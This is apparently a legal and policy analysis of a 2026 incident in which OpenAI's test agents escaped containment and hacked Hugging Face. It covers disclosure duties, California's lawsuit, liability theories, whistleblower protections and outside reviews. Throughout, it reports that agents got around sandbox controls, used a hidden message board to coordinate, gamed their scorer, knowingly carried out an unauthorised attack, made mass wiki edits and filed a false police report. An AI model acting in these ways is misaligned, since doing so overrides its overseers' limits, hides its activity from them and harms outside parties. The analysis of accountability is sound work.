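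OpenAI might respond that the main model was a prototype that it never put on the European market. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. According to OpenAI, an agent using a version of that model with reduced safeguards ran code on one of Hugging Face's production servers. A report would have gone to the authorities, so the absence of a public one doesn't show whether OpenAI filed one.

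Incident databases generally have a lower threshold for what counts as an incident than these laws do. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the attack as an incident because a malfunction led directly to the compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure. An AI system produced that classification, which has no legal force, but most people would probably agree with it.

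### Which company do the securities rules reach?

Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

The rules define a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. An agent's attack on another company is conducted through the developer's systems, so it meets the first part of this definition. If it harms only the other company, it does not meet the second part, because the developer's own systems and information are not endangered. The four-day rule therefore applies mainly to the company that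 suffers the damage.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were all unlisted at the time of the incidents. If OpenAI had been listed, its July incident would have met the definition, because its agents took over part of its research network and read its stored secrets. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the incident was material. It paused its largest training run, which suggests that it was. Anthropic's incidents probably would not have met the definition, because its models are not known to have endangered Anthropic's own systems.

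Alphabet and Meta were publicly listed. The four-day rule probably did not require Google to tell investors in May about the three break-ins, because they happened on other companies' servers and, with Gemini reportedly taking nothing, would be financially trivial for Alphabet. A listed developer may still have to mention such incidents in its regular reports if they lead to costly lawsuits or restrictions on its products. It must also never mislead investors about them.

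### What an investor should look for in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic made its securities filing in October 2026, before its public offering and after it had published accounts of all four of its own incidents, so the filing was unlikely to reveal them for the first time. It is useful to investors because the law holds a company to a stricter standard in an offering document than in a blog post. People who buy shares in the offering can sue over a material false statement or omission without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors are liable too, unless they can show they made a reasonable investigation.

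An investor should check whether the filing says that Claude has broken into other companies' systems or only that it could. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over a similar distinction. Google had found a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, but Alphabet continued to describe such problems in its filings as mere possibilities. A company would face the same problem if it warned that "our models may access third-party systems without authorisation" when they had already done so.

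The explanation for an incident also affects what a developer should disclose. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models were partly at fault, which implies continuing costs for training, monitoring and perhaps delayed releases. A filing made in October should reflect that conclusion.

### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

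The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Some of those messages may be notices to victims that OpenAI has not named.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In his reported remarks, he did not dispute either number or explain the difference.

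The larger number is probably reliable because the state got it from OpenAI, which could easily expose a misquotation. The smaller one depends on how the state counted, since the July attack could be one incident or several, and a single blog post can describe many. Neither number measures how serious the unpublished cases were. An agent opening a forbidden web page and one stealing a password might both count as a loss of control.

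OpenAI explained in September why it had published less than it knew. It said it had always treated misalignment mainly as a research question and described examples in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and promptly notified the victim and the public, but it classed the messages on DseWiki as another example of misalignment. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

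The wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into any of Europe's reporting categories, as The Next Web pointed out, and it probably falls outside California's too. But OpenAI's agents had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to someone else's website, and OpenAI needed to tell the owner regardless of how it classified the incident.

On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases from the previous six months. The policy covers which examples OpenAI will disclose and what each report will contain. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. If the state's figures are right, more than 50 incidents were still unpublished two months later. Some may have been too minor for the policy to cover.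 Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published a list giving each incident's date and severity and whether it affected a third party.

No public document shows whether the board's Safety and Security Committee knew about any of the 80 incidents beyond the published ones.

### Cruise, and the danger of an incomplete account

The closest precedent involves a driverless car. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

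Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The staff planned to play a video of the whole event and "let the video speak for itself". In some of the meetings a poor internet connection kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The company also left the dragging out of its account to journalists, because its leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that the Cruise car had caused the original collision.

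Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published its report in January 2024. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, and concluded that Cruise had fundamentally misunderstood its duty to be open with the government and the public. They did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators.

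The consequences came largely from how Cruise reported the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state's motor vehicle department believed the company had misrepresented what happened. The chief executive resigned in November, and nine other executives lost their jobs in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports. It later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

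A company can give regulators a great deal of material and still mislead them if it doesn't point out the worst fact. If an AI developer's agent deletes a customer's data, for example, the developer tells a regulator very little by handing over thousands of pages of agent logs unless it also says, in one sentence, that the agent deleted the data.

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, similarly described the escape and the attack but did not mention that agents had been communicating with one another. The day before, responders had disabled the repositories that the agents used as a message board. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board at the Black Hat conference on 5 August. The company had called its findings preliminary, and the announcement's writers may not yet have understood the significance of the repositories. There is no evidence that OpenAI gave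 a regulator an account it knew to be incomplete, as Cruise admitted doing.

Cruise needed a permit to operate, which the state could take away within weeks, whereas OpenAI needs no licence to run a hacking test. Cruise also had to report a crash with injuries to the federal regulator within a day, but an AI developer may first have to debate with its lawyers whether it must report a break-in at all. Officials eventually saw the whole video of the Cruise crash, so they could compare it with what the company had told them. A regulator that depends on the developer's logs cannot check the developer's account this way unless the victim kept good records, as Hugging Face did.

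Quinn Emanuel's investigation would be easy to copy. The firm reported to the boards and examined what managers said, to whom and when. OpenAI says its outside experts, including CrowdStrike, worked for its outside lawyers. Companies often use that arrangement to keep findings confidential in court. Nobody has published a comparable examination of how OpenAI informed regulators and victims.

### Early and partial, or late and complete?

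Early statements contain mistakes. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July described the main model as "pre-release", which the company corrected a week later, and Anthropic had to withdraw much of its July explanation. Readers who saw only the first versions may still believe the errors.

Waiting until the end of August to publish a complete report would have been worse for the people affected. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it was still assessing whether customers' data was affected, but users could immediately follow its advice to replace their access tokens. The notice also prompted OpenAI to contact the company.

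A developer can avoid most of the harm from early mistakes by saying what it does not yet know and posting corrections where readers of the original will find them. OpenAI handled corrections well, adding dated updates to the top of its July announcement. Europe's Code of Practice takes a similar approach, setting deadlines for a quick initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California allows a developer to amend its report if it learns more.

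The best argument for withholding details is security. When agents find an unknown flaw in widely used software, publishing it immediately would help criminals attack everyone else who uses it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to reporting such flaws to the software's maker. On 21 July OpenAI accordingly referred only to "third-party software", and it named Artifactory a week later. Victims may also want privacy, which could explain why Organization 1 is still anonymous.

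These reasons for withholding information apply only to particular facts, and usually for a limited time. A technical detail becomes safer to publish once the software's maker has released a fix and users have installed it. A date, a count of incidents or the job title of the person who approved a test would hardly help an attacker. By late August OpenAI had described the agents' methods in enough detail for a specialist to follow each step, but had still not said who decided to restart the tests on 7 July.

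## Who is legally answerable for what the agents did?

No court has yet ruled on who is liable for the attack on Hugging Face. The agents cannot be liable, because the law does not treat software as a person that can be sued or own assets. That leaves OpenAI and perhaps some of the people who run it. California sued the company in November 2026, and advocacy groups have brought two other suits. People already disagree about how to describe the attack, and their choice of words may influence how much of it a judge attributes to OpenAI.

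### Were the agents "rogue"?

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues object to calling the agents "misaligned" or "rogue". People at OpenAI set the agents' goals, chose which safeguards to remove and decided to carry on after warnings. The writers argue that investigators help the company present the attack as new and unforeseeable if they start by asking why the model behaved as it did. The writers would treat the attack as a conventional failure of safeguards, which they call an "AI model hazard".

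Their evidence is the 64 days between the first warning signs on 26 May and the shutdown of the last version of the model on 29 July. The decisions to continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July support their argument, because people made both. But the writers overstate parts of their case. They write that the tests "allowed" agents onto the open web, but OpenAI says the agents got around controls meant to keep them off it. They also apply the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the board that staff found on 27 June. METR and Redwood Research took those figures from the board that agents set up in July, so staff saw less in June than the article suggests.

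OpenAI says that nobody intended the attack and that every major AI lab has met the same problem. Good evidence supports both points. Google, Meta and Anthropic have confirmed break-ins of their own, and when researchers replayed Anthropic's and the UK institute's incidents, the models often attacked again. Because researchers can reproduce this tendency, it is fair to call it "misaligned".

The two accounts are compatible. If a dog known to bite gets out through a broken gate, the dog did the biting and the owner is still responsible for the gate.

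A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without such a law in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

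AB 316 still lets a company argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Calling a model misaligned can weaken that argument, because a company that has published research on its models' cheating will struggle to say that cheating surprised it. California has built part of its case against OpenAI on model behaviour, although Nguyen and colleagues fear that attention to such behaviour helps the defence. The state's Attorney General alleges that the company was "well aware" that its models can often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish a task.

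### What California alleges

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against OpenAI Group PBC and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The state also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders that would let it add people or companies later. Because the Foundation is a defendant, a court order could bind the body that appoints the company's directors.

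The state brings one claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody meant to deceive. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. A judge can decide this claim by comparing what OpenAI's staff wrote with what they did, without asking what the agents knew or wanted. OpenAI could answer that it did run its models in sandboxes, as it had said, and that one sandbox failed.

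The other claim is public nuisance, which Xinhua describes as interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. This claim fits the facts less easily, because the July attack mainly damaged one company. The state therefore has to show a continuing danger, and it points to later discoveries, including agents' unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding health information.

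California judges have applied nuisance law broadly. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. By analogy, documents showing that OpenAI's managers understood the danger to outsiders before July would make the state's case much stronger.

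The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes OpenAI's fullest reply, in which the company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. OpenAI took all these steps after the attack. They may persuade a judge that it needs less supervision now, but they do not answer the allegations about May, June and early July.

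According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta repeated on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". He was using the phrase loosely, since the suit is against the company and is not a shareholder claim against its directors. By early December there was no news of a ruling or of a formal answer from OpenAI.

### What the penalties could come to

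The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. By the state's count, OpenAI has not disclosed at least 53 losses of control. If a judge counted each of those as one violation and held both defendants responsible, the penalty would be 53 × 2 × $2,500, or $265,000. By comparison, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in 2025.

The law does not define a violation, so the judge decides what counts as one. The table shows how much that choice matters, assuming the full $2,500 and two liable defendants.

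| What the judge counts as one violation | Number | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each undisclosed incident | 53 | $265,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each agent action that Hugging Face recovered | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each Californian misled about OpenAI's safeguards (invented number) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

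Counting agents or their actions as separate violations is unlikely to succeed, because the law punishes business practices and a judge could see the whole attack as the result of one practice. Counting misleading statements has better precedent. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California judges counted individual misleading communications that Johnson & Johnson had circulated. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising.

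Even the first row isn't certain, because keeping an incident quiet breaks the law only if OpenAI had a duty to disclose it or if silence made its other statements misleading. When setting the amount, the judge must also consider how serious and wilful the conduct was and what the defendant can afford.

### Profits and court orders

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and return money it improperly obtained. Private plaintiffs generally cannot recover such profits under the Unfair Competition Law, but a law in force since 2024 lets the attorney general seek them. The profits would be hard to identify because OpenAI never sold the main model behind the attack. The state would have to show that lax testing brought other products to market sooner, or that false assurances won customers. If it proved either, the sum might be far larger than the penalties.

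Court-ordered changes would more directly affect how OpenAI is run. OpenAI wrote its own 30-minute pause rule and can change it at any time. If a judge put a similar rule in an injunction, the company would need the court's permission to drop it, and each intentional breach could bring a penalty of up to $6,000 and a finding of contempt. The judge could also order OpenAI to report every loss of control to the state, which would settle the dispute over its obligations to investigators.

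Judges have no special skill in designing sandboxes, and a detailed order could be out of date within months. To avoid these problems, a court could appoint an outside monitor. It could also assign responsibilities rather than specify the engineering, for instance by requiring a named person to approve each test that runs without the usual safeguards.

### Computer crime: whose intent?

Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime under federal and California law, and the victim can also sue. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. California's equivalent requires the offender to act knowingly, but it covers anyone who knowingly causes another person's computer to be accessed without permission.

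A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is testing the California statute. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking an injunction but no damages, and that OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". LASST was not hacked itself, but it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but money spent only on preparing the lawsuit does not count.

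Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The transcripts give the claim about the agents some factual support. One agent wrote that the attack would be unauthorised and harmful, then joined in anyway. If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would treat it as strong evidence. But no court is known to have treated a model's written reasoning as its developer's knowledge. In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered a trading program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and it relied on what the programmer had known. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is less helpful when nobody wrote the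 rule that led to the harm.

In the classic American case on out-of-control software, decided in 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose program spread across the early internet much faster than he expected and crashed computers. The court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. OpenAI's staff differ from Morris on intended access, the point that decided his case, because he wanted his program to enter other people's machines, whereas they wanted the agents to attack only the targets in the test.

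Under the usual test for wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court set out in 2011, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The on-call staff on 27 June did the opposite, since they investigated the alert and accurately described what they found. The executives who received the emails about poor monitoring are a more plausible target, but a plaintiff would need evidence that they expected break-ins and kept monitoring weak to avoid hearing about them, rather than to release models on time.

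A plaintiff could also try adding up what different employees knew. A federal appeals court let a jury do this in a 1987 banking case, so that a bank could not escape liability by dividing its knowledge among departments. Other courts have been reluctant to establish criminal intent this way. The argument would not help a plaintiff much here anyway, because OpenAI's staff did not know, even collectively, that the agents were about to enter Hugging Face.

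On the public evidence, a prosecution over the July attack looks weak. The case would be stronger for a later attack if managers had restarted the same kind of test, with the same gaps, after learning what it led to. Proving knowledge could also be a problem for LASST's proposed injunction, part of which would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authority. An escape that surprised everyone might not breach that part. Congress also ruled out suits under the federal act for negligent software design, so a victim whose real complaint is a badly built sandbox would need another legal basis for suing.

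### Negligence: was the harm foreseeable?

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused it a loss. It would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in.

In California, everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others unless there is a good policy reason for an exception. This duty applies even between companies that have no contract, so it can protect the hosting firm in the earlier puzzle example. Foreseeability is a major factor, but the duty does not require that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular. A judge would ask whether a reasonable developer would have expected agents to escape and damage someone's systems.

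That was foreseeable by 7 July, because agents in a test of hacking ability had already taken over one of OpenAI's own services. California's phrase "entirely foreseeable" is harder to defend for late May, when the warning signs were much weaker.

American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case to decide whether a precaution was reasonable. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its cost is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose live monitoring of a test costs $50,000 and an escape would cost outsiders $5 million. Leaving the monitor off would then be careless if the chance of an escape were above 1%. OpenAI already had such a monitor, so the extra cost was mainly running it on these tests, and the chance of an escape had plainly risen by 7 July.

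OpenAI could use its remark about "every major AI lab" to argue that it did what other careful developers did. Common practice is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether a company was careful enough. In 1932 the judge who later devised the formula held a company responsible after two of its tugs lost barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warning, and few other tugs had them either. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

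Incidents at other developers also make it harder for a developer to excuse future attacks by its agents. OpenAI could not have learned from Anthropic's incidents before the attack on Hugging Face, because Anthropic did not find them until late July. A developer whose agents break into a company in 2027 will not be able to argue that it couldn't have known about these incidents.

Hugging Face would also have to prove that reasonable care would have prevented its loss. A pause on 27 June might only have delayed the attack. Hugging Face has a stronger argument about the missing monitor, because OpenAI itself estimates that the monitor's current version would have raised the alarm in time.

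California judges usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade after a gas leak led residents to leave a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Hugging Face has a stronger case than those businesses because the agents entered and altered its own machines, although a judge would still have to decide whether that counts as damage to property. Customers who only lost access to a service for a day would probably recover nothing from the developer.

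### Is an agent like an employee?

If a bakery's van driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the bakery has to pay, even if it trained him well and told him to slow down. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not the employer was careless. Under this rule, Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI made a mistake.

The rule suits agents in several ways. OpenAI gave them a task and tools and wanted the results. An employee who breaks instructions while trying to do the job is usually still acting in the course of work. An agent also has no personal business to pursue, so its developer could rarely say that it was acting outside its work.

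The agents' motive complicates the question of who is answerable, because they were mainly trying to fool OpenAI's scorer. They resemble a salesman who burgles a competitor to learn how to fake his own sales figures. He is cheating his employer as well as stealing from the competitor, and judges might disagree about whether he was acting in the course of his work.

The rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit does not cover AI agents, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The developer remains responsible for how it uses its instruments, so the victim usually has to prove that the developer was negligent.

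Legislators could change this by making a developer liable for an agent's acts as if an employee had done them. AB 316 does much less, since it removes one defence and the victim must still prove everything else. A judge might come close to the same result by treating tests of hacking models without safeguards as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that taking care would be no defence. Courts have mostly limited that rule to physical dangers.

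The case for such strict liability is that the developer benefits from the test and can best control the risk. The main objection is that developers might test less, and so learn less about what a model can do before customers use it. Strict liability would also help little after a disaster that the developer could not pay for. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a share registration document from November in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

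Four groups filed that complaint, the other advocacy suit, on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They share some lawyers with LASST. They allege unauthorised acts by several companies' agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police that officials attributed to an Anthropic model. OpenAI argues that California has singled it out, because other companies' agents have been involved in such incidents too. The plaintiffs cite that as a reason to sue the whole industry. Like LASST, they ask for court orders and no damages.

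### Why no victim has sued

No company the agents affected is known to have sued. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported in late July that Clement Delangue preferred his public requests to a lawsuit and wanted to treat the attack as a problem for the whole field. The Hungarian site PCWPlus' *Nem perelné az OpenAI-t a Hugging Face, de kártérítés szeretne*, citing CNN, reported on 1 August that Hugging Face was not suing for now.

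Hugging Face has time to change its mind about suing. The federal computer crime law gives victims two years to sue and California's gives them three, counted from the act or from when they discover the damage. But Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Nvidia acquired Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion in September. Nvidia may not want to sue OpenAI because it sells chips to the company.

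There are also ordinary reasons not to sue. OpenAI could demand Hugging Face's internal security records as evidence and might argue that Hugging Face's own lapses contributed to the breach. A court would award only the losses Hugging Face could prove, whereas Delangue was asking for computing power that other researchers could use. For a smaller victim, legal fees might exceed the damage.

### Federal, Senate and other state inquiries

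The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is not known to have brought charges against either company.

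Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to provide internal communications and explain its leaders' reasoning about the attack. He also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" The Senate cannot fine OpenAI or award damages, but documents about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July would help people who can sue. It is not clear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

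Nguyen and colleagues list further inquiries by the attorneys general of Alabama and Montana, and by a coalition of states. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and on 28 September it asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further. None of these actions is known to have produced a result concerning the Hugging Face attack. At least eight states had sued over ChatGPT by mid-November, but those cases concern what the chatbot told people.

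### Could an executive be personally liable?

To hold executives liable for a company's wrongs, a plaintiff normally has to show that they took part in the wrongful conduct or directed it, because their position alone does not make them liable. Florida is trying to show this about Sam Altman, whom its Attorney General accuses of reckless and wilful conduct. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's ten counts include negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A ruling that Altman is personally liable for decisions about ChatGPT would encourage similar claims over the attack, though the facts are different.

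For the July attack, a plaintiff would first have to find out who approved the restart on 7 July. Altman reportedly leaves most security decisions to others. California has named no executive so far, but it could still name one in place of a placeholder defendant. Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation into both OpenAI and Altman.

Executives run a clearer risk if they mislead investigators. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a crime. He had hidden a data breach by hackers while the agency was investigating Uber over an earlier one. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI has done anything similar.

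The commission can also bind an executive without a criminal case. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the commission alleged that the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had failed to put reasonable security in place. Its 2023 order applies to him personally. If he runs another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there too.

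## Can employees and outside assessors act as a check on management?

OpenAI's employees saw agents getting around their sandbox weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and outside investigators later worked out why the agents had attacked. Both groups can discover things that directors and courts learn late, if at all. But managers decide whether employees keep their jobs and how much outside assessors may see, so both groups take a risk by challenging management.

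### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. On 8 October the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI answered the next day.

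| Question | The three employees | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why did they lose their jobs? | Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | A breach of trust, unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out |
| Did they break the rules? | They followed the norms of the time, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation | They violated clear policies on handling sensitive information |
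| Was their contact with outside groups a problem? | It was part of their jobs | OpenAI has not publicly given it as a reason |

Korbak's account is the most relevant to outside oversight. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say she had access to the inbox for recruiting work, had asked IT to remove that access, and reported the mistake within minutes.

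OpenAI has been less specific. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said its internal investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the three had disclosed. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

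Neither side has established why the dismissals happened. OpenAI has not published its investigation or the rules it says the three broke, so outsiders cannot judge how clear those rules were. The letter does not identify a safety warning that managers punished anyone for raising. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can share too much information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce confidentiality more strictly against people whose work embarrasses it.

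The timing attracted criticism. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), points out that two days earlier OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The three former employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict assessors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so the first has not happened, but the dispute over access continues.

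The letter also asks OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups. That would help whichever account is right, because staff who don't know what they may share will probably share less.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's complaint deserves attention because he knew how the company reported on safety, but it is one person's judgement of a large organisation. Resigning also weakens oversight in one way, because someone who leaves can't see what the company does afterwards.

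### What California's whistleblower law protects

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report certain dangers, if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher or a security responder would probably qualify, but a salesperson who overheard them discussing a danger would not.

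The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

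The two employees emailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. SB 53 can protect reports to those executives, but it may not cover these emails, because a complaint about a general weakness does not necessarily describe a specific danger large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. The emails would have a stronger claim to protection if they said OpenAI was breaking a commitment in its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to keep those commitments.

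Even with protection from retaliation in place, the executives could still have ignored the emails. Another part of SB 53 does more to get warnings heard by requiring large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors who received a report about weak monitoring this way would find it much harder to argue later that they had seen no red flag. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI used the channel before July.

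The law offers little protection for the conversations Korbak describes. METR is a private organisation, so it is not on SB 53's list of people and bodies to whom employees can safely report. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking, but it too mainly protects reports to public authorities and people inside the company. Legislators could add approved outside assessors to SB 53's list, although some developers might then give fewer of them access.

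### What METR and Redwood could not examine

OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research to investigate the July attack. It limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, supplied the agents' transcripts and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators still contradicted OpenAI about why the agents had attacked.

The investigation's limits were a bigger problem for questions about management, because they excluded the warnings in May and June. Tests resumed on 7 July, the first day the investigators covered, but the agents' transcripts could not show who had approved the restart or what that person knew. To find out, the investigators would have needed staff messages, incident records and interviews with the managers involved, and the right to insist on getting them.

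### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also checked Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

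The review's finding of "low risk" rested on the models' limited capability, so it holds only until the models improve. A director at Anthropic who took it as an endorsement of the company's controls would have misread it.

METR had access to an internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could therefore have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

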